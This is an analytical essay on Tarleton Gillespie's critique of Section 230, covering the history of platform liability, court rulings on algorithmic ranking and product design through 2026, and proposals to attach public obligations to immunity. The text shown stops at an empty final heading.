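# Tarleton Gillespie on Section 230 and the public duties of platforms

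## Section 230 and the word "platform"

Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar, argues that social media companies shape public speech rather than merely carry it. In the United States, a statute called Section 230 gives these companies broad legal immunity. Gillespie concludes that this immunity should come with obligations to the public, and that services that select what their users see should bear more liability than they do now.

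Gillespie works at Microsoft Research and has a post at Cornell University. Microsoft has its own interests in this subject because it owns the professional network LinkedIn and the search engine Bing, and sells generative AI. But the core of Gillespie's argument predates his connection to the company. He was an assistant professor at Cornell when he gave a talk at Harvard, *The Politics of Platforms*, in January 2010. He defines a platform as a service that hosts and organises users' material for public circulation without having produced or commissioned it. In *Governance of and by platforms*, on the scholarly blog Culture Digitally, he listed Facebook, YouTube and Twitter as examples, but also app stores, Tinder, Etsy and Bing.

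Platform companies have long described themselves as mere conduits. In *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries*, Gillespie attributes this partly to their founders' sincere belief and partly to a wish to avoid obligation or liability. The question of liability first arose over libel.

### Two lawsuits and an amendment

American libel law sorts people who spread a statement by their control over it. A publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a libel it repeats as if it had written it. Jeff Kosseff (2010), in *Defending Section 230*, quotes a court that applied this rule even to a publisher who names the original source and disowns the claim. Distributors, such as bookshops, libraries and newsstands, are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the material was defamatory. Telephone companies were treated as conduits, with no liability for what callers said and a duty to serve everybody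 without discrimination. Gillespie later proposed a hybrid category for services that are neither publishers nor conduits.

Online services had no obvious place on this scale. CompuServe, a dial-up service, carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about the journalism business produced by a contractor. Cubby and a co-plaintiff sued CompuServe over statements in the newsletter. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a federal trial court in New York granted CompuServe summary judgment, a win without a trial. The judge reasoned that CompuServe had no more editorial control over the newsletter than a library has over its books, and could be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel.

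Prodigy, a rival service, fared worse. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused the securities firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud. Prodigy likened itself to a bookshop and pointed out that it could not read every message before it appeared. But it had content guidelines, software that screened messages, and "Board Leaders" who deleted the ones that broke the rules. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, ruled that these measures amounted to editorial control and therefore treated Prodigy as a publisher.

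Prodigy had not yet lost the libel case. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that a trial would still have to settle whether the statements were false and whether the company had taken sufficient care. Even so, the case gave services a bad incentive to avoid moderation, because a service that deleted some offensive posts but missed a libel risked being treated like Prodigy, while one that moderated nothing was fairly safe, as CompuServe had been.

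Two members of the House of Representatives, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, offered an amendment to reverse this. On the House floor in August 1995, Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" and argued that Congress ought to encourage services to screen what reached children. Valerie Brannon and Eric Holmes (2024) note in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, that in the same speech Cox also said he wanted to keep the federal government from regulating content online. Bob Goodlatte, another supporter, argued that no company could take responsibility for editing the thousands of pages that would arrive every day from all kinds of sources. Kosseff writes that Prodigy itself lobbied for the immunity, together with civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

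Cox's further aim is awkward for Gillespie because it suggests that Congress left public duties out on purpose. But there is also some evidence on the other side. The negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills removed House language stating that the act gave the Federal Communications Commission no authority to regulate the internet.

The amendment became law as part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which otherwise restricted online content. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to display "obscene or indecent" material online to anyone under eighteen. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency rules as unconstitutional, but the Cox-Wyden amendment survived because it was not at issue in the case. The name "Section 230" comes from the amendment's place in the older Communications Act.

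### What the statute provides

Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, and it provides two main protections. Under (c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Under (c)(2), a provider is not liable for voluntarily and in good faith restricting material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It is also not liable for giving others the technical means to restrict such material.

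The words "good faith" appear only in (c)(2). Brannon and Holmes report that courts have also applied (c)(1) to decisions to take material down, which makes the requirement less important because a company need not show good faith under (c)(1). Many terms of service describe the resulting position as "the right but not the responsibility" to delete.

Immunity under (c)(1) applies only to material from another "information content provider". The term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information, so a company has no immunity for material it is even partly responsible for creating or developing. Courts apply the test to each piece of content separately. A newspaper's website can have immunity for a reader's letter but not for the paper's own reporting.

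Section 230 has few exceptions, but they are large. It does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, certain communications privacy laws, or any state law consistent with it. In 2018 Congress added an exception for certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution. Since 1998 the section has also required services to tell new customers that parental-control products are available, which is the only positive duty it imposes.

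Because of the intellectual property exception, copyright follows a different rule. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives hosts a safe harbor, which protects them from liability for infringing uploads they do not know about. Unlike Section 230, the DMCA requires a host to act once it learns of an infringing upload in order to keep that protection.

In 1997, a federal appeals court decided Kenneth Zeran's suit against America Online. An unknown user had advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing on the service and listed Zeran's home telephone number for orders. Zeran received threats and complained to the company, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one took its place. He argued that Congress had protected companies only from liability as publishers, so a company that had been warned was still liable as a distributor. The court disagreed. It read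 Section 230(c)(1) as barring any suit over a publisher's traditional functions, including deciding whether to remove content, and most other appeals courts followed. Kosseff defends this reading by pointing to the broad wording of the law. Critics such as the law professor Daniel Solove argue that a website should lose its immunity once it has been notified of harmful content.

Even the word "immunity" is now in dispute. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit called Section 230(c)(1) an affirmative defence. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a strong defender of the statute, objected that its main value had been getting bad cases dismissed early.

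In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), Gillespie describes Section 230(c)(1) as protecting intermediaries that "merely provide access" to the internet or other network services. The statute is broader than that. It defines the protected services to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and organise it, so it covered some selection from the start. Gillespie quotes this definition but says its drafters could hardly have anticipated Facebook's News Feed. That seems right as history, though it doesn't help a court decide where the definition stops.

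### One word, several audiences

The word "platform" does not occur in Section 230. Internet companies took it up later, and Gillespie (2010), in *The politics of 'platforms'*, asked how they benefited from using it. His main case was YouTube, which Google bought in October 2006 for $1.65 billion. A few months later, YouTube, which had called itself a "website", a "forum" and a "community", added the term "distribution platform" to the standard paragraph in its press releases.

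The oldest meaning of "platform" is a raised, level surface to stand on. The word can also mean a basis for advancement, or the set of positions on which a candidate runs. In computing, it means a system on which other people can build and run programs. In 2007 the software entrepreneur Marc Andreessen tried and failed to hold the industry to this last meaning, arguing that something you can't program isn't a platform. Gillespie thinks the looser usage draws on all four senses. All four suggest something flat and open that supports whatever people do on it without taking part.

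The word "platform" was useful to YouTube because the company had several groups to please. It described itself to users as "the best platform for people to share their videos", to advertisers as "the YouTube marketing platform", and to media partners such as Warner Music as a "powerful distribution platform". These groups wanted different things. Advertisers were wary of appearing beside amateur videos, and YouTube did not want to weaken its defence in copyright suits by earning money from infringing videos. Gillespie cites an estimate that YouTube paired advertisements with only 9 percent of what it streamed to American users.

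The word also appeared in political debates in Washington. A Google analyst praised a bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, for keeping the internet an "open platform for innovation, competition, and social discourse". In 2008 Senator Joe Lieberman asked YouTube to remove videos he regarded as Islamist training propaganda. YouTube removed some of them and defended the rest by saying diverse views made it a "richer and more relevant platform".

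In those cases the company was advertising its importance, but in liability disputes the same image helped it play down its role. The media company Viacom was then suing YouTube over infringing uploads, and YouTube argued that the DMCA's safe harbor protected it. The image of a platform implies that a service only supports its users, so they are the ones liable for what they do on it. In its court papers, Viacom avoided the image and typically called YouTube a "distributor".

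Gillespie argues that the word "platform" makes it harder to see how these services limit and shape what appears on them. In 2008 YouTube announced that it would algorithmically demote sexually suggestive and profane videos on its "Most Viewed" and "Top Favorited" pages. Visitors would naturally take those pages for a record of what other users had watched and liked, and they had no way to know how far YouTube had adjusted it. YouTube also gave copyright owners ContentID, a tool that finds matching audio and video automatically. Around the end of 2008 Warner Music used it to send thousands of takedown notices, some of them to amateur musicians who had filmed themselves playing along to a record. That episode is evidence against YouTube's neutrality, but it also shows a problem with liability rules that depend on notice, since complaints are easy to send and can lead to the removal of lawful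 material along with unlawful material.

The article's evidence comes mostly from what companies said about themselves in press releases, blog posts and policy statements. It adequately shows that YouTube used the word "platform" with every audience, but not that the word swayed a judge or a legislator. The word cannot have created the immunity, since Congress passed Section 230 ten years before Google bought YouTube. At most, it helped companies keep a protection that lawmakers had written with older services in mind. Gillespie correctly expected such terms to pass from marketing into law. Eric Goldman, in *The United States' Approach to "Platform" Regulation*, observes that US legislation now uses "platform", a term he considers problematic.

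### Governance of and by platforms

Arguments about regulating platforms tend to conflate two kinds of rules, which Gillespie distinguished in an essay he circulated in 2016. The *SAGE Handbook of Social Media* published it in 2017 under a slightly different title, *Regulation of and by platforms*. Governance *of* platforms means the rules that states impose on the companies, above all rules about liability for what users post, while governance *by* platforms means the rules that the companies impose on their users.

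*Custodians of the Internet* bases its account of the rules that states impose on a UNESCO report, *Fostering Freedom Online*, by Rebecca MacKinnon, Elonnai Hickok and colleagues, which distinguishes three regimes. The United States has *broad immunity*, the most lenient. Most European Union countries have *conditional liability*, under which a service is not liable for illegal material that it did not produce and does not know about, but must respond when a court or the state asks for removal. China has *strict liability*, under which a service must actively prevent unlawful material from circulating, often in direct cooperation with the government. Some countries, in sub-Saharan Africa for example, had no law on the matter. The team did its research in the first half of 2014, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *New UNESCO Report* (2015), so the research is more than a decade old.

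American law also includes a conditional regime for copyright, the DMCA, so a YouTube video can fall under one rule for libel and another for its soundtrack. American companies serve users nearly everywhere, so the regimes also have effects across borders. According to Gillespie, Twitter responded by hiding a post only from users in the country whose government had objected, and by disclosing what it had removed and at whose request. Google, which also had other motives, withdrew from China rather than filter its search results as the government required, while LinkedIn stayed and complied.

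Companies have many reasons to govern their users even where no law requires it. They may hope to head off new legislation, or to keep users whom harassment would drive away. Advertisers do not want their products next to pornography or a xenophobic rant. Gillespie also thinks some of the people who run these services are sincerely committed to the communities they host. Section 230 is a form of governance *of* platforms, and much of its effect has been to leave governance *by* platforms to the companies' discretion. Nearly all of them remove much more than the law requires, and Gillespie thinks their rules probably affect users' experience more than legal rules do.

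## The case that platforms are more than intermediaries

In *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries* (2018), Gillespie bases an argument about liability on his observation that companies govern their users. Despite the title, he grants that platforms are intermediaries in the literal sense, since they stand between people who speak and people who might want to listen, though he notes that all traditional media do too. He rejects the legal sense, in which an intermediary is often not liable for what it passes on.

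Gillespie does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Moderation is the main thing platforms offer. Anyone can build a site where people post whatever they like, but it would probably fill up with hate and pornography and its users would leave.
2. Platforms moderate (by removing, filtering and suspending), recommend (through news feeds, trending lists and personalised suggestions) and curate (through featured content and front pages). They combine these methods to "tune" what each user sees.
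3. Platforms therefore constitute public discourse as well as carry it.
4. This makes them neither conduits nor content providers. A telephone company delivers messages and may not monitor them, while a broadcaster makes something for an audience. A platform takes in messages like a telephone company and assembles them into something more like a broadcast. Gillespie calls this a hybrid.
5. Law that rests on the two older categories fits hybrids badly.

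Even people who disagree with Gillespie about the law accept much of what he says about moderation. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who spent years at Google, is very wary of changing Section 230. But in *Internet Platforms*, she reports that Facebook had over 7,500 people moderating and reviewing content in 2018 and that YouTube expected to pass 10,000 that year. She also agrees that a social network has to remove offensive posts to keep its users and advertisers.

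Gillespie's claim that platforms constitute public discourse is also plausible, but very broad. He thinks a platform starts to do this once it does anything except list posts in reverse chronological order. Comment threads, tags and search all count. Most websites with users would qualify, so the claim isn't enough by itself to determine who should be liable.

The argument is weakest on the law. Section 230 already treats services that moderate as something between publishers and conduits, and its definitions include some selection of content. Gillespie replies that platforms far exceed those definitions, which might cover how YouTube hosts, sorts and queues videos but not ContentID.

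Gillespie has a point, because Section 230's definitions determine who can claim protection but not which of their activities it covers. Congress also mainly wanted to encourage the removal of content. Just Security's *Curating Cyberspace* contrasts excluding speech with promoting it, using the example of a newspaper, which is not liable for the op-eds it rejects but can be liable for those it prints. A statute could similarly protect deletion without protecting promotion. A better version of Gillespie's claim would be that American law has a third category, but courts have put too much into it.

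### Where Gillespie draws the line

Gillespie presents his liability rule as "one possibility", in which Congress could recommit to Section 230 but examine closely which platforms, or which parts of them, deserve it. A platform that delivers what a user's friends or followers say is a conduit and would keep its immunity, including for moderation in good faith. It becomes a hybrid when it selects some content over other content to improve the experience and keep users on the site, but ranking by relevance to a search query does not make it a hybrid.

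Under Gillespie's proposal, hybrids would be "more liable for the content they assemble", even when users wrote all of it. In his view, Facebook became a hybrid when it replaced a reverse-chronological list of posts with an algorithmically selected News Feed. He also classes marketplaces such as Airbnb, Etsy and Uber as hybrids, and says they should not be able to use Section 230 to avoid discrimination law.

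Suppose somebody falsely states that a named accountant steals from her clients. That person is always liable for the statement, but the liability of the company that carried it varies.

| How the statement travels | Gillespie's category | The company's position today | Under Gillespie's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telephone call | Conduit | Not liable | Not liable |
| A feed of friends' posts, newest first | Conduit | Immune | Immune |
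| Results of a search for the accountant's name, ranked by relevance | Not a hybrid | Immune | Immune |
| A feed that promotes the post because it attracts comments | Hybrid | Immune in most courts, doubtful in the Third Circuit | "More liable" |

Gillespie does not specify what "more liable" means. The law could treat the company with the ranked feed as a publisher, liable from the start, or as a distributor, whose liability depends on what it knew. A court might instead ask whether the company designed its ranking carelessly. Gillespie mentions discrimination by marketplaces but does not say which other wrongs he has in mind. He also does not say whether a company should answer for all of the harm or only for the part due to the extra readers it supplied.

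A company that loses immunity can still win in court, because the plaintiff has to prove that the company broke a legal duty and caused the harm.

Another difficulty is that the line depends on purpose. Search companies sell advertising and want people to come back, so relevance is hard to separate from retention. A company that pushes abusive posts down its feed is also selecting some content over other content to improve the experience. Gillespie presumably doesn't mean to penalise this, since he wants to protect good-faith moderation, but his wording does not distinguish demoting abuse from promoting outrage.

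### Keller's objections

Keller raised related problems in a response to Olivier Sylvain that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, had argued for reducing immunity when platforms curate content and target it at particular users. Much of Keller's response also applies to Gillespie.

Keller considers two reasons why curation might cost a platform its immunity, the first being that the platform is no longer neutral. She finds the word "neutral" too unstable to be useful. She notes that the European Union's highest court protects only "passive" hosts, yet it found Google immune for the content of advertisements that Google ranks partly by payment. A rule against algorithmic curation would also catch search engines, whose whole product is ranking. She also borrows Eric Goldman's point that any order, whether chronological or alphabetical, imposes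 some hierarchy.

Gillespie's exception for search deals with one of these problems. Goldman's point does little to weaken his argument. Chronological order does favour people who post often, but Gillespie's concern is with companies predicting what will hold a reader's attention, and chronological order doesn't depend on that.

The other possible reason is that curation gives a platform knowledge of unlawful content. Keller doubts that ranking software provides much of that knowledge. In the accountant's case, a prediction that many people will comment on the post is not evidence that the accusation is false. But if a complaint alone counts as knowledge, companies will remove lawful posts to avoid liability.

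Keller supports this last worry in *Internet Platforms* with research from Berkeley and Columbia on notices sent under the DMCA, the copyright statute. Of the requests to remove pages from web search, 28 percent rested on debatable legal claims. Another 4.2 percent were clearly wrong because the sender didn't own the work, an error rate that would affect 4.5 million web pages. Some smaller services said they granted every request.

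These figures are good evidence about takedown notices but weaker evidence about ranking. A company liable only for what it promoted could stop promoting a doubtful post and leave it where the author's followers would find it. The author would still lose readers, but probably fewer than if the company had deleted the post.

Keller also argues that wealthy companies can hire lawyers and moderators to cope with new liability, while start-ups cannot. The line Gillespie draws has no exception for small services.

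Gillespie replies to the defenders of Section 230 in general. He says they tend to treat even the smallest change as the end of the internet, when there is "a great deal of room" between complete immunity and total liability. That is true, and the DMCA is one example of a rule in between, but Keller's evidence comes from the DMCA. Anyone proposing another intermediate rule has to show that companies could apply it without removing too much, and Gillespie doesn't show this.

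### What the Roommates.com case decided

Gillespie cites as a precedent a suit against Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for housemates. On his reading, the site lost its immunity because it asked users for personal details and then used an algorithm to choose which profiles to show each user. That reasoning would be close to his own argument that platforms are more than intermediaries.

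The full Ninth Circuit in fact ruled more narrowly in 2008. Roommates.com required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and filtered listings by the answers. Gillespie mentions race, which was not one of the required questions. The court held that a site helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Requiring the answers and filtering by them met that test because housing law allegedly forbade discrimination on those grounds. The court contrasted this with ordinary search engines, which do not filter by unlawful criteria, and left the site immune for whatever users wrote in an open comments box.

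In 2012 a panel of the same court decided that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a housemate, so the questions were lawful and Roommates.com won despite having lost its immunity. The case supports liability for selecting on a forbidden ground, which could matter for Airbnb, but it offers little support for holding a company liable for selecting whatever will keep people scrolling.

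Later judges have mostly used the case to protect companies. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) cites it for the principle that a site does not contribute materially to unlawful posts merely by giving users "neutral tools".

### Is ranking a kind of publishing?

Before 2024, federal appeals courts generally held that Section 230 protected ranking. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had directed Hamas material to people likely to be interested in it. The Second Circuit held that arranging and distributing other people's material is what publishers do, and that using an algorithm makes no difference. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. Facebook would be a hybrid under Gillespie's distinction, so the ruling went against his view.

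*M.P. v. Meta* (2025) had the same outcome. The daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit compared ranking to a newspaper editor's decisions about where to place a story. Newspapers are liable for what they print, but Section 230 rules out publisher liability for users' posts, so a platform is better protected the more its ranking resembles editing. Gillespie objects to platforms having both an editor's freedom and a conduit's immunity.

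The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, sued Google over YouTube's recommendation of the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit ruled mostly for Google in 2021. Two years later the Supreme Court declined to address Section 230 because the complaint appeared to have little chance of succeeding anyway. It therefore did not rule on the distinction Gillespie draws.

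Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, had filed a brief supporting Google. They argued that they had meant the law to cover new technologies, and that recommending videos was much like the curation that services already did in 1996. Legislators' statements made decades later have limited legal weight. Still, the brief weakens Gillespie's point that the drafters could not have foreseen News Feed, since Cox and Wyden think the statute covers such feeds anyway.

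### Ranking as the company's own speech

*Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws limiting how platforms could moderate, then gave plaintiffs a new argument. The Supreme Court said that platforms make "expressive choices", which the First Amendment protects, when they use their own standards to decide what their feeds display and in what order. The Court did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and it did not rule on Section 230. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* reads the decision narrowly, as covering only state interference with what platforms choose to display.

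The Third Circuit extended this reasoning the next month in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's feed had recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos, which encourage viewers to choke themselves, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died trying it. The court reasoned that if a feed is the company's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the company's own under Section 230, which shields companies only from liability for information "provided by another". According to Insurance Journal (2024), Judge Patty Shwartz acknowledged that this departed from earlier rulings, including her own court's. She also suggested in a footnote that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

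The Third Circuit's line in *Anderson v. TikTok* is very nearly Gillespie's, with the same exception for search, but the court's reasoning is different and more vulnerable. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* objects that hosting a post is also an expressive choice, so by the same logic Section 230 would not protect hosting either. Even McBrien (2024), who thinks the court got the right result, would have preferred an argument from the statute (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*). Gillespie's version avoids Techdirt's objection because it rests on the difference between delivering and selecting, not on whether something counts as speech.

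Calling a feed speech also gives the company a constitutional defence. A New York appeals court accepted this defence in a suit by families of people killed in the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, who said social media had addicted and radicalised the gunman. Goldman describes the 3-2 ruling of July 2025 in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. Under the ruling, Section 230 protected the companies if their feeds were publishing other people's content, and the First Amendment protected them if the feeds were their own speech. The First Amendment defence does not cover every kind of content, since newspapers can invoke it and still lose libel suits. It is much stronger for racist conspiracy theories, which are generally lawful to publish. Gillespie's line would have removed only the Section 230 defence.

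In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that requires parental consent before companies use algorithmic feeds to deliver content to children. The judge reasoned that predictive algorithms that show users "interesting" content are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, complains that the ruling protects a company's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. Gillespie's line also treats blocking and recommending differently. The ruling makes feeds easier to regulate, but it undercuts *Anderson*, where TikTok lost its immunity because its feed was speech.

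The Ninth Circuit declined to follow *Anderson* in April 2026. Two Rohingya women had filed a proposed class action against Meta, seeking at least $150 billion over violence against their communities in Myanmar. They argued that the ranking system Facebook introduced in 2009 boosted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that likes and comments then encouraged users to post more. In Gillespie's view, almost exactly this change made Facebook a hybrid. The Ninth Circuit held that matching users with content is publishing, even when the users haven't asked for that content. It also found no plausible allegation that the algorithm had treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others that drew the same reactions.

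All three judges nevertheless thought their court's precedents had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, compared recommendation to the work of a marketer or matchmaker and endorsed *Anderson*. Judge Ryan Nelson thought personalised algorithms were more clearly outside the statute's protection than generic ones. Berzon saw no such difference. Gillespie's distinction doesn't separate the two either, because it depends on why a company selects content rather than how closely it tailors the selection.

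The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) think the conflict between the Third and Ninth Circuits may force the Supreme Court to take up the question.

### Suits over product design

Many plaintiffs now try to avoid the question of ranking by arguing that the product itself is defective. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The harm did not depend on anything other users had posted. In a 2025 case against Twitter, the same court held that Section 230 does not necessarily bar claims about defective tools for reporting content. The line Gillespie draws does not address either kind of claim, because neither involves selecting posts.

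Suits over social media addiction are harder to classify because they often combine the design of the service with the posts it delivers. Meta and Google lost one in Los Angeles, where a young woman said their services had harmed her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta responded in June 2026 that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, so Section 230 should defeat her claim. In August the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 addiction suits proceed without deciding how far the statute covers them, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026).

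If such claims succeed, they could reach further than Gillespie's rule. A feature that encourages compulsive use might create liability even on a service that lists posts chronologically.

The Buffalo families lost again on November 23, 2026, when New York's highest court ruled against them 4-3. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority held that the gunman's actions were not a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their services, and it did not rely on Section 230. For Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan, it upheld the dismissal under Section 230 because the families had not specified which features of those services were addictive. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the dissenters pointed to the gunman's diary, where he called himself an online "addict".

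Gillespie's rule would probably not have saved the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, since it removes an immunity but does not help plaintiffs prove causation. But the majority limited its ruling to cases where the alleged addiction harmed someone other than the plaintiff. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, concludes that ordinary addiction suits remain possible in New York. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, had little doubt that a plaintiff could link a platform's design to mental health harm in young users. She also questioned whether what modern platforms do counts as a traditional editorial function, the test her court had used for Section 230 immunity.

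## Public obligations in return for immunity

Gillespie's liability rule would affect only the services that select what their users see. His second proposal would apply to everyone who relies on Section 230, including the conduits he would leave immune. He calls the statute "an enormous gift to the young Internet industry" and thinks Congress missed its chance to ask for something in return.

The companies received the right, but not the responsibility, to police their services. Instagram's terms of use, for example, reserved the power to remove, edit or monitor content and disclaimed any obligation to do so. Gillespie contrasts this with telephone companies, which had to serve every customer in return for a monopoly, and broadcasters, which had duties such as providing news, weather alerts or educational programmes in return for a licence. He claims that American regulation always attached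 such duties to gifts of this size.

Goldman thinks it is a mistake to call Section 230 a gift to "Big Tech", because it protects small services and individual users just as much. Telephone companies and broadcasters are also doubtful precedents, because courts give them weaker First Amendment protection based on the unusual structure of their industries, and in 1997 the Supreme Court refused to extend that treatment to the internet. A monopoly or a broadcast frequency also excludes competitors, while anyone with a website can rely on Section 230.

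Congress can attach conditions to an immunity, as it did in the DMCA. But American courts generally don't let the government make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. If the First Amendment forbids Congress from imposing a particular duty directly, Congress probably can't make that duty a condition of Section 230 immunity either.

Gillespie also argues that platforms have public obligations regardless of the immunity Congress gave them. In 1927 the philosopher John Dewey defined a public as everyone who is indirectly affected by other people's dealings, seriously enough that someone has to take care of the consequences. Gillespie applies this definition to platforms. A person who never saw a fraudulent news story on Facebook may still worry that other voters did. In his view, a company this important to public debate has an "implicit contract" with the public, which may differ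 from the contract its users accepted.

In *Custodians of the Internet*, Gillespie writes that no court will ever hold a platform to this contract. Facebook and Twitter had no legal duty to remove false news and had never promised to carry only reliable information. He expected public opinion to enforce the contract instead, because people were holding the companies accountable for fake news anyway and kept expecting more of them.

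That has proved only partly right. Public pressure helped push Facebook into fact-checking after the 2016 election, but in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it did so that April. Public opinion is divided and it changes, and Gillespie observes that people complain about moderation at one moment and about its absence at the next. If anything, the unreliability of public pressure strengthens the case for writing the duties down.

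### The twelve proposals

Gillespie lists twelve duties that might accompany the immunity. He describes them as "parameters for how moderation should be conducted" rather than as outside standards for what platforms must remove.

Three of Gillespie's proposed obligations would let outsiders inspect how platforms moderate content. Platforms could be required to report moderation data to the public or a regulator, share data with qualified academics, and build in ways for researchers, journalists and users to run their own audits. When Gillespie wrote, the companies' voluntary reports mostly covered takedown requests from governments. Facebook and YouTube had only just begun to publish figures on users' complaints and on what the companies removed on their own initiative.

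Four more proposals would bring in outsiders. A regulator could help platforms share good practice without raising antitrust concerns, and could review the big platforms' procedures in an advisory role. A panel of experts, regulators and activists could oversee moderation, with access to the companies' data. Each platform could be required to appoint a public ombudsman, or a single "social media council" could hear complaints about all of them.

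Gillespie would also have platforms help fund digital literacy programmes and the non-profit groups that advise platforms and support harassed users. Moderators, many of them temporary or contract workers, would get basic labour protections such as health insurance and better care for the psychological harm the job can cause. Users could move their block lists and flags between services. Congress would re-examine Section 230 and the duties attached to it at regular intervals.

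The remaining proposal is for minimum standards, which might cover response times, appeals or "the worst content". A minimum standard for the worst content is hard to distinguish from a rule about what to remove, so this proposal doesn't fit Gillespie's description well.

Standards for accuracy would be harder still. Del Harvey, who ran trust and safety at Twitter, used a hypothetical example to show that the company could handle a billion tweets, get 99.999 percent of them right, and still get 10,000 wrong. At 99.9 percent, it would make a million errors. No company could obey a law that punished every mistake, but with enough staff it could meet a requirement to answer every appeal within a week.

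Gillespie cites the DMCA as a precedent for the periodic review, because the Library of Congress revisits a list of exceptions under it every three years. That review belongs to Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which bans breaking digital locks, and it decides only which uses are exempt from the ban for the next three years. Gillespie's footnote instead cites Section 512, the safe harbor for hosts, which has no such review. The DMCA is therefore a precedent for updating exceptions on a schedule, but not for reopening an immunity.

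### Citron and Wittes on reasonable steps

Danielle Citron, a law professor, and Benjamin Wittes, editor-in-chief of the website Lawfare, propose a different condition for Section 230 immunity. In *The Problem Isn't Just Backpage* (2018), an article Gillespie cites with approval, they describe a classified-advertising site that helped sex traffickers avoid detection by accepting anonymous email addresses and photographs without identifying data. The site was still immune under the usual reading of the statute.

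Citron and Wittes (2017), in *The Internet Will Not Break*, proposed that Section 230(c)(1) should protect only a provider that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". The provider would have to show that its response was reasonable, and courts would allow for differences between services. A provider that failed the test would lose only its immunity. Citron and Wittes thought Twitter would probably pass for its response to terrorist groups, since it had removed nearly 377,000 accounts in the first half of 2017. They doubted that Omegle, a video-chat site whose operators knew sexual predators used it, would pass.

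They compare platforms to car makers, which had almost complete protection from liability for crash injuries through the 1960s. The protection weakened as the industry matured, and cars became much safer.

This condition covers less than the duties Gillespie proposes, because it concerns only unlawful uses. Much of what worries Gillespie, including most political misinformation and a good deal of online bullying, is lawful in the United States. But the condition has more force, since people harmed by a careless company could sue it. It is also less predictable, because nobody can be sure which steps are reasonable until a court has ruled, whereas a regulator can tell a company in advance what an annual report must contain.

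In *How To Fix Section 230* (2022), Citron narrowed the condition to intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and cyber harassment, and asked lawmakers to spell out the steps using lessons from the trust and safety profession. Citron (2023) concedes that the 2017 article did not explain how reasonableness would work in practice. A statutory list of required steps would look a lot like Gillespie's procedural duties, with loss of immunity as the penalty.

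### The cost to small services

Reason's *The Worst Section 230 Bill Yet* argues that many smaller services could not afford full trials and would severely suppress speech or close. That objection applies more to Citron and Wittes's proposal than to the duties Gillespie suggests, which would lead to fewer trials and more paperwork.

Gillespie later stressed that paperwork can also favour large companies. In *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (2020), he, Patricia Aufderheide and seven other scholars warned that rules written with Facebook or YouTube in mind would probably apply to every service and could strengthen the companies best able to comply.

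One of them, Ysabel Gerrard, describes two apps that grew faster than their owners could manage. Fling, which let users send pictures to strangers, employed a full-time team to keep out obscene photographs, but Apple still removed it from the App Store. Secret, an anonymous app, was once the most downloaded in eight countries, but its founder shut it down because his team could not control what users did. Companies like these may not have the staff to comply with a German law that gives platforms 24 hours to delete obviously unlawful posts, but looser rules might expose their users to abuse. Gerrard does not choose between the two approaches, but suggests that governments could help start-ups that grow unexpectedly fast.

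### Disclosure and the First Amendment

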